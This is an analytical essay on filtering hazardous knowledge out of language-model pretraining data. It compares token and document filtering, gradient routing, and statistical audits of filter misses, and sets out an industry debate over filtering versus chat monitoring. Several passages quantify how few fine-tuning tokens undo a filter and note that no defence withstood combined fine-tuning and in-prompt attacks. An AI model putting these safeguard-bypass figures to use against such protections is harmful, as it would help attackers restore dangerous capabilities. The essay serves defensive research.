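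For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. When developers scale model size and data in proportion, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with roughly 22 million parameters, and the model trained with document filtering did about as well as one with roughly 330 million (own arithmetic).

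The 7,000-fold figure is probably the less certain of the two. An unfiltered model with 61 million parameters, the smallest size in the series, corresponds to about an 890-fold slowdown (own arithmetic), so the larger figure seems to come from extending the curve beyond the models the researchers trained. The 7,000-fold figure also doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much compute to restore the knowledge. Fine-tuning the 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the unfiltered level took about nine times as many tokens after token removal as after document filtering (own arithmetic).

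Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models. Results on other tests were mostly consistent with the loss measurements. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical exams, while their scores on subjects outside biology and medicine did not fall noticeably. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly. It also made answers to open-ended medical questions much less accurate, though the paper reports the reduction as 10-fold in one place and up to 20-fold in another.

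Starting loss masking 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so filtering only the annealing data would probably achieve much less than filtering from the start. When the models were trained to refuse medical questions, the one with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily tell familiar text from text it has never seen, which could help it learn when to refuse.

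### Wrong labels and weak labels

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of classifier errors by flipping token labels at random before filtering. Before any flipping, their best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping one label in ten raises this to about 19% (own arithmetic). Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further increases had less effect once the rate was high. Real errors may do more or less damage than random ones, because a classifier tends to make the same mistake throughout one kind of text.

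A lower threshold can compensate for a classifier's tendency to miss unwanted tokens. Suppose a corpus has 100 million unwanted tokens and 900 million others. A strict threshold that catches 80% of the unwanted tokens leaves 20 million of them. A lower one might catch 99% but also discard 40% of the other text, leaving 1 million unwanted tokens and 540 million others. A large enough model may still learn the other subjects from what remains. In the experiments, as models trained on more aggressively filtered text got larger, they came closer to combining poor medical knowledge with good general knowledge, but they were worse at everything else than models trained with milder filters.

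The researchers conclude that even bad classifiers can become effective filters this way, but they varied the threshold only on their best classifier. A weak classifier may score some unwanted text so low that no practical threshold catches it.

The results on weak labels are more useful to a developer with few good labels. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents, and every token was given the label of its sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens than those trained on the autoencoder's labels, but the filters built on them fell further behind the autoencoder-based filters as models grew. This suggests that a developer could train a token classifier on existing document labels, such as those for the WMDP papers, without first finding features for each hazard.

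In another test, the researchers trained a weak classifier on top of a 13-million-parameter pair of models, then used its labels to train a classifier on top of the 224-million-parameter pair. The larger classifier ended up more accurate than the weak one when both labelled tokens, but less accurate when both labelled whole documents. One possible reason is that each document provides many token labels but only one document label, so random mistakes in the token labels have more chance to average out.

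### A partial replication

*DETER*, an independent study from the Swiss university EPFL, repeated token removal as a baseline for its own method. Its models also trained on FineWeb-Edu with medicine as the target. Document filtering removed 20% of tokens, and token filtering removed 15%, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows how much each filter raised loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with an unfiltered model, and how many medical tokens of fine-tuning it took to undo the filter's effect on medical loss.

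| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token filter | Biology, document filter | Biology, token filter | Fine-tuning tokens, document filter | Fine-tuning tokens, token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +2.39 | +0.49 | +0.80 | 130,000 | 160,000 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +2.47 | +0.30 | +0.61 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +2.61 | +0.40 | +0.72 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
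| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +3.04 | +0.44 | +1.01 | 100,000 | 230,000 |

Token filtering removed more medical knowledge than document filtering at every model size, and its advantage was greatest in the largest model, which agrees with Rathi and Radford's results. But it also did more damage to biology knowledge. With either filter, medical loss rose about three to four times as much as biology loss (own arithmetic), so the results show that token filtering was stronger, but not that it was more selective. They don't refute the claim that token filtering spares biology, because the study did not match the two filters on medical loss, trained each model only once, and used a different optimiser.

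Token filtering also had a more modest effect on fine-tuning. In the largest model, it raised the number of tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers by a factor of 2.2, compared with about nine in Rathi and Radford's larger model. An attacker still needed only 230,000 tokens, about 0.001% of the model's pretraining text (own arithmetic). Matching that loss is easier than acquiring all of the unfiltered model's medical knowledge, but such a small number of tokens is a reason not to treat a large compute slowdown as strong protection against fine-tuning.

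Training directly against the removed text made the model more resistant to fine-tuning. The method in *DETER* periodically adjusts the model to make medical documents harder to predict, and fine-tuning then needed 2.09 million tokens. However, a harmless document wrongly included in this set would do more damage than under ordinary filtering, because the model would train against it. *DETER* therefore used a strict threshold for the set, with 94% precision and 51% recall.

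### From medicine to weapons

Medicine is a broad subject with its own vocabulary and makes up a large share of an educational corpus. The dangerous part of weapons knowledge is much smaller and is often expressed in ordinary words. A temperature or quantity, for example, may be harmless in one procedure and hazardous in another. A token classifier trained to recognise a subject would hide the technical names but might leave these details in place. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that autoencoders for small models may lack suitable features for harder subjects, and that their classifier finds text related to a subject rather than the text that contributes most to a capability.

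Some dangerous skills are also harder to separate from useful ones than medicine is from biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive cybersecurity.

Because hazardous tokens are rare, most flagged tokens would be false alarms, as with documents, and the gaps left by hiding them would probably be concentrated in chemistry and biology. A model may learn little from a paper with many gaps, and the words around a gap can still hint at what was there. A sensible compromise would be to drop documents that are mostly hazardous and hide tokens only in mixed ones.

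Results from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters may not hold for much larger ones. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. *Modular pretraining enables access control*, a post on the Alignment Forum, provides some evidence on scale from models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between retained and removed capabilities grew with model size, including under ordinary data filtering.

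### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that keeps the unwanted text in the training data but tries to confine what the model learns from it to parameters that the developer can delete afterwards. Each training example produces a gradient, which specifies how to change every parameter so that the model predicts the example better. Gradient routing blocks part of this change, depending on what the example contains.

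*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant that reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and treats three groups of text differently.

| Text | Reserved parameters | Other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as unwanted | In use and updated | In use but not updated |
| Confidently labelled as wanted | Set to zero | In use and updated |
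| Unlabelled or uncertain | In use and updated | In use and updated |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method can tolerate missed documents because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved parameters hold most of the unwanted knowledge, unlabelled text on the same subject also mainly changes those parameters, even though nothing prevents it from changing the others. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients.

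The first test was to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) left unlabelled. After the parameters meant to hold Spanish were deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the remaining parameters (own calculation). With ordinary filtering, a model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. The leak was smaller in larger models, but the largest model tested had only 64 million parameters.

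Their test on real data was less clear-cut. They tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The model with gradient routing performed worse on biology than models trained on filtered text with the same general performance, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Gradient routing needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Fine-tuning took 92 million biology tokens to restore the lost performance, the same number as after the broader filter.

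The Spanish test probably overstates how well the method would make up for a hazard classifier's misses. The researchers chose which Spanish stories to leave unlabelled, and these closely resembled the labelled ones. The documents that a hazard classifier misses may resemble the labelled ones much less, so the reserved parameters may absorb less from them. The Wikipedia labels had natural errors, but biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, far more than weapons-relevant text would in a real corpus.

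Two 2026 papers extend the approach to more realistic designs. *Modular pretraining enables access control* describes an 800-million-parameter model that learned virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code in separate removable modules. Depending on which modules were in place, it matched each of five models trained on differently filtered data. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* proposes moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts in a mixture-of-experts model. During this step, hazardous text updates only those experts and the component that assigns tokens to experts.

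A developer can get two models from one training run this way, a complete one for trusted researchers and a reduced one for everyone else. But the complete model contains all the hazardous knowledge, so the developer has to protect its weights from theft. Training on filtered text doesn't produce a complete model that needs this protection. No published work seems to compare token filtering and gradient routing on the same data, and *DETER* leaves a comparison with Shilov and colleagues' method to future work.

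## Checking what a filter missed and what it achieved

A filter's misses are harder to count than its false alarms, because they are scattered among the hundreds of millions of documents it kept. Published recall figures are mostly measured on hazardous documents that someone had already found by other means. Even an accurate count of misses doesn't show how much a model will learn from them.

### Why a reported recall can be too high

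O'Brien and colleagues had their judge label only web documents that their word list had already flagged, so the list's reported recall of about 98% doesn't account for hazardous web documents the list missed. The roughly 195 misses in the test set (my calculation) must all have been WMDP papers or rewrites of them.

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. Suppose a hospital does a biopsy only when a patient's scan looks suspicious. Every confirmed case will then have had a suspicious scan, so the scan will seem to find every case even if it misses half of them. The same bias can inflate the measured recall of a word list. If the web contains 1,000 hazardous documents and the list flags 600, a judge that reads only flagged documents can confirm at most those 600. Recall calculated from them is 100%, but true recall is 60%.

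The 98% is therefore good evidence about scientific papers and rewrites of them, but it doesn't measure how many hazardous documents the list missed among the roughly 375 million pretraining documents it never escalated. The list's recall on the web could be close to 98% or far below it. Any developer who collects test documents with search terms, or with an earlier version of the same filter, will have this problem. Developers can fix it by labeling some documents that the filter did not flag.

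### Sampling the documents that stayed in

The simplest audit is to have experts label a random sample of the documents the filter kept. Finding nothing hazardous in the sample doesn't prove that the rest are safe. If a share *p* of the kept documents is hazardous, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If experts find no hazardous documents in a sample of 10,000, the true rate may still be as high as 0.03%. In a corpus of 410 million documents, about the size of the one used for *Deep Ignorance*, that would be about 120,000 hazardous documents (own arithmetic).

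Whether 120,000 is a lot depends on how many hazardous documents the corpus originally contained. The word list flagged about 3.9 million documents that were hazardous by the judge's broad standard. If experts had checked 10,000 unflagged documents by the same standard and found no hazardous ones, the list could have missed at most about 112,000, and its recall would be at least 97%. If they had found ten hazardous documents, the best estimate would be 375,000 misses and a recall of 91% (95% interval about 85% to 96%; own arithmetic). An audit of this size could therefore have come close to confirming the published figure, or shown that it was too high.

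The same audit is of little use if only documents with detailed weapons information count as hazardous. If the corpus contained only 4,000 such documents and the filter missed all of them, a random sample of 10,000 documents would still have about a 91% chance of containing none (own arithmetic).

Sampling by score band makes better use of the labels. The developer sorts the kept documents by their hazard score, samples more heavily from the bands where misses are likely, and then scales each result up to the size of its band:

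estimated misses = Σ (documents in band × hazardous share of the band's sample).

The table shows an invented audit of 10,000 labels in a kept pile of 400 million documents.

| Score band (invented example) | Documents kept | Labelled | Found hazardous | Estimated misses (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 390 million | 8,000 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 146,000 |
| Middle | 9 million | 1,000 | 10 | 90,000 |
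| Just below the threshold | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

A simple random sample of 10,000 documents would include only about 25 from the top band and find about five hazardous documents in total. Its estimate of 190,000 misses would have a standard error of about 87,000, compared with 30,000 for the banded sample. However, the banded sample gives a slightly weaker limit on the low band. That limit would have been 120,000 if the developer had sampled all bands in proportion to their size (own arithmetic).

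Moving many more labels out of the low band would be a mistake, even though labeling there finds no hazardous documents. The classifier's most confident errors fall in that band, and it is so large that even a tiny miss rate adds up to many missed documents.

In a cascade, the documents that the first stage clears have no classifier score. The developer can run the classifier on a random sample of them, perhaps ten million, to estimate how many fall in each score band and choose which to label. Bands can also be based on format, length or language. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the multilingual nature of internet text among the reasons filtering is "deceptively difficult". A word list made from English papers will probably miss most hazardous text in other languages, and a sample that isn't divided by language may contain too little of that text to reveal the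 problem.

### Letting a judge do the audit

At five minutes per document, experts would need about 830 hours to label 10,000 documents. A language-model judge could label far more, but it also makes mistakes, and when hazardous documents are rare, most of the documents it flags will be harmless.

Two error rates are enough to correct the count. Sensitivity is the share of hazardous documents that the judge flags, which is another name for its recall. Specificity is the share of harmless documents that it clears, or one minus its false-positive rate. The share of documents the judge flags is then

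flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.5% of the kept documents, the estimated prevalence of hazardous documents among them is (0.015 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01), or about 0.5%. About two-thirds of the flags are then false alarms (own arithmetic).

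Shen and colleagues call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and note that it is sensitive to errors in the two rates when there are few human labels. In a hazard audit, nearly all of this problem comes from errors in specificity. If the true specificity were 99.5% instead of 99%, the estimate would double to 1.1%, and if it were 98.5%, the estimate would be zero. Measuring specificity on 1,000 harmless documents leaves a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, too large to distinguish these cases reliably (own arithmetic).

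A valid interval has to include this uncertainty. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test that does. They wanted to certify that a language model's failure rate is below some tolerance, but the same method can check whether the hazardous share of a kept pile is below a tolerance *α*. It has three steps:

1. Experts label a small set of documents and the judge labels the same set, which gives estimates of its sensitivity *r* and false-positive rate *f*.
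2. The developer calculates what share the judge would flag if the true rate were exactly *α*. This is *α*′ = *f* + (*r* − *f*)*α*.
3. The judge labels a large set. The pile passes if the flagged share is below *α*′ by a safety margin.

For a 5% risk of wrongly passing a pile, the margin is

1.645 × √[*α*′(1 − *α*′)/*N* + *α*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *α*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀],

where *N* is the number of documents that only the judge labelled, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of hazardous and harmless documents that experts labelled. The first term under the root reflects chance in the large sample, and the other two reflect uncertainty about the judge.

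Suppose the earlier judge labels 100,000 documents, the tolerance is 1%, and experts have labelled 500 hazardous and 2,000 harmless documents. The judge would be expected to flag 1.94% of a pile exactly at the tolerance. The margin is 0.37 points, so a pile with 1.5% flagged would pass. With only 1,000 harmless documents, the margin would grow to 0.52 points and the same pile would fail (own arithmetic). Labelling another million documents with the judge would barely narrow the margin, because about 96% of the variance comes from the estimate of its false-positive rate.

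In this example, the experts' labels alone would have supported the same conclusion about as firmly if the 2,000 documents had been a random sample of the kept pile (own arithmetic). Feng and colleagues prove that their test is more powerful than one using only the human labels when the judge is good enough. For rare hazards, this roughly means the judge's false-positive rate has to be well below the tolerance (own calculation). Their main illustration uses a tolerance of 25%, which makes this condition easy to meet. An audit that aims to show a rate below 0.03% would need a judge with hardly any false positives.

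Shen and colleagues' method estimates the prevalence and both error rates together, limiting the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. A version that also divides the data by the judge's confidence, much like sampling by score band, had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the strongest alternative they tested, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce. They too studied the failures of language models, which are probably far more common than hazards in a filtered corpus.

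For very rare hazards, a better use of a judge is as a screen, with experts reading everything it flags. The false alarms then drop out of the count, and specificity no longer affects the estimate:

prevalence = confirmed hazards / (documents judged × sensitivity).

If the judge reads 100,000 kept documents and 0.03% are hazardous, it will flag about 1,030, and experts can check those in about 86 hours. If they confirmed no hazards, that would put the rate below about 0.003%, or 13,000 documents in a corpus of 410 million (own arithmetic). That limit is about nine times lower than the one from 10,000 expert labels, and reaching it takes a tenth of the experts' time.

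The weak point is the judge's sensitivity. A judge that finds 95% of hazardous papers may find only half of the hazardous forum threads, and the limit would then be nearly twice as high. If the developer measures sensitivity only on documents that an earlier filter found, the estimate will again have verification bias. The test examples should therefore include formats the filter is likely to miss, and experts should read a small random sample of the documents the judge cleared.

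### From missed documents to learned knowledge

Raising a filter's recall from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the hazardous documents that would have remained. The effect on the model may be much smaller, because the same fact can appear in many documents. If a fact appears in *k* documents and the filter catches each one independently with probability *r*, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − *r*ᵏ.

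| Documents containing the fact | At least one survives at 95% recall | At least one survives at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

(All values own arithmetic, assuming independent errors.)

A filter with high recall can thus remove most facts that appear only once or twice, but at least one copy of a widely repeated fact nearly always survives. One surviving copy may not be enough for a model to learn a fact, so these figures are closer to a worst case. They also leave out what a model can infer by combining harmless texts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) gives the example of combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques.

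Classifier accuracy is only a rough guide to how well a filter works. Chen and colleagues found that the judge with the best F1 score made their filter worse. Developers can test a filter directly by training models on filtered and unfiltered data and comparing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining data interventions as potentially powerful, but experiments on them as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. This makes it hard to predict how well a filter will work before committing to a full training run.

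The same document suggests using methods that attribute a trained model's behaviour to particular training examples. A developer could take the hazardous questions that a filtered model still answers correctly and search for the documents that contributed most to those answers. Unlike a random audit, this search would target the missed documents that most affected the model's answers. It could also show that no single document was responsible for an answer, and that the model had combined information from ordinary science. Attribution is uncertain, so experts would still have to read the documents it found.

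### Wei's objection and O'Brien's reply

Anthropic's published experiments gave a fairly positive picture of filtering, but Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at the company, has since explained on X why Anthropic decided it was not the right approach for chemical and biological weapons. He accepts that it has an attractive property. If a model knew little about a dangerous subject, the company would not have to worry about users getting past its safeguards or about someone stealing the weights. His objection has three parts:

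- Removing only documents directly about chemical and biological weapons had fairly small effects on what models could do.
- Broader filtering had mixed results. More research might have improved them, but he thinks it would probably have meant removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, and he doubts that the lower risk would be worth the loss to science.
- Models increasingly use tools to do their own research, so gaps in what they remember matter less. Anthropic also tried to filter data related to this ability, but that did not provide enough assurance.

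Wei prefers screening chats with Constitutional Classifiers, which a company can update when a new attack appears. He allows that filtering pretraining data could suit other subjects with few harmless uses, such as papers on how to keep AI systems under control.

Kyle O'Brien, co-lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that Wei's account leaves out details readers need to judge it. Wei gave no figures for how much dangerous and neighbouring knowledge the models lost. He didn't say whether the filter was a simple word list or had several stages, or whether the team replaced removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. He also left unclear whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

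O'Brien considers replacement data especially important. In his team's work, adding more general biology made up for most of the lost harmless knowledge. Their filter brought scores close to chance on the version of the WMDP biology test without answer options, and he reports no notable loss on MMLU's biology questions. On the harder-to-guess multiple-choice version of WMDP, the filtered models stayed 9 to 12 percentage points above chance.

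Wei's first point may not conflict with Anthropic's published result. The 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues reported amounted to only 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, which Wei could fairly call a small effect. The result is also weak evidence of how filtering would affect a far more capable model, which has more knowledge to lose but may be better at reconstructing what is missing. O'Brien and others have wanted to study how filtering works at different model sizes, but he says they have lacked the compute.

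O'Brien suggests that a company could train one model on filtered data for nearly everyone, then continue training a copy on the removed text for registered scientists. If few people need advanced dual-use biology, most users would lose little. The second model would reduce the loss to science, but the company would have to check who the scientists were and protect a second set of weights. This approach would also have limited benefit if useful research in chemistry and biology draws on the removed knowledge more widely than O'Brien assumes.

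Wei's argument about tools is the hardest to answer, because it would apply even to a perfect filter. A model that can search the web may find the removed information and use it. A company could stop this by monitoring what the model reads and writes, but the same monitoring would also catch hazardous answers from memory, so filtering would add less. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues partly support Wei's argument, since their filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, gave some protection, but none of their defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with hazardous information in the prompt.

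Still, a model that didn't learn something in training can look it up only if the information is available and the model recognises what is relevant. A company that hosts the model can also block or log the search. A filter might therefore slow an attacker even when it can't stop one, though neither side has published a measurement of this for a current frontier model with search tools.

The strongest part of O'Brien's reply concerns models with public weights. Users of these models can switch off any monitoring, so a comparison with Constitutional Classifiers doesn't apply. In his summary of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien writes that filtering seems effective at preventing unsafe knowledge, "though there are limitations and open questions". Wei was explaining a choice for a company that hosts its models and can monitor how people use them. Both can be right, but their arguments conflict most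 directly over theft, because stolen weights give an attacker control of a hosted model.

### What developers have disclosed

Chen and colleagues' figures come from models trained for their experiments, so they don't show how filtering affected any released Claude model. When Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it activated its stricter ASL-3 protections as a precaution. In the announcement, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, the company said it could not rule out the model significantly helping people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make CBRN weapons. Any filtering of the training data had not limited the model's knowledge enough for Anthropic to rule out that risk. OpenAI has confirmed filtering CBRN text from the training data for released models, but it gave no error rates.

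Filtering is an established part of how developers describe their safeguards. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers five current practices. Data filtering and post-training techniques change the model itself, monitoring and access control apply once it is in use, and pre-release evaluations inform the decision to deploy it. Some of these practices don't depend on the model lacking hazardous knowledge.

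The Frontier Model Forum took a similar view a year earlier. It advised combining filtering with other measures and called for research into which harmful outputs filtering could prevent by itself. When discussing other ways to limit what a model knows, such as unlearning, it noted that developers relied more on safeguards applied after deployment because they could implement and assess those more reliably. Developers probably did so partly because a filter's misses are hard to count.

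According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers differ widely in how much they share about their safeguards, and evidence on how well safeguards work in real use is limited. For filtering, these gaps matter most when the weights are public, because nobody can recall a released model if the filter turns out to have missed a whole format or language. The AI Security Institute notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly.

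A developer could publish much better evidence without revealing its filter terms or any hazardous text. An audit report would need to state what counted as hazardous, how many of the kept documents in each score band were labelled by people and by language-model judges, how many of those were hazardous, and the upper limit on the number of hazardous documents missed. Scores for otherwise identical models trained with and without the filter would show what it achieved. For the largest models, the second training run may be too expensive, and a developer would have to rely on smaller ones.
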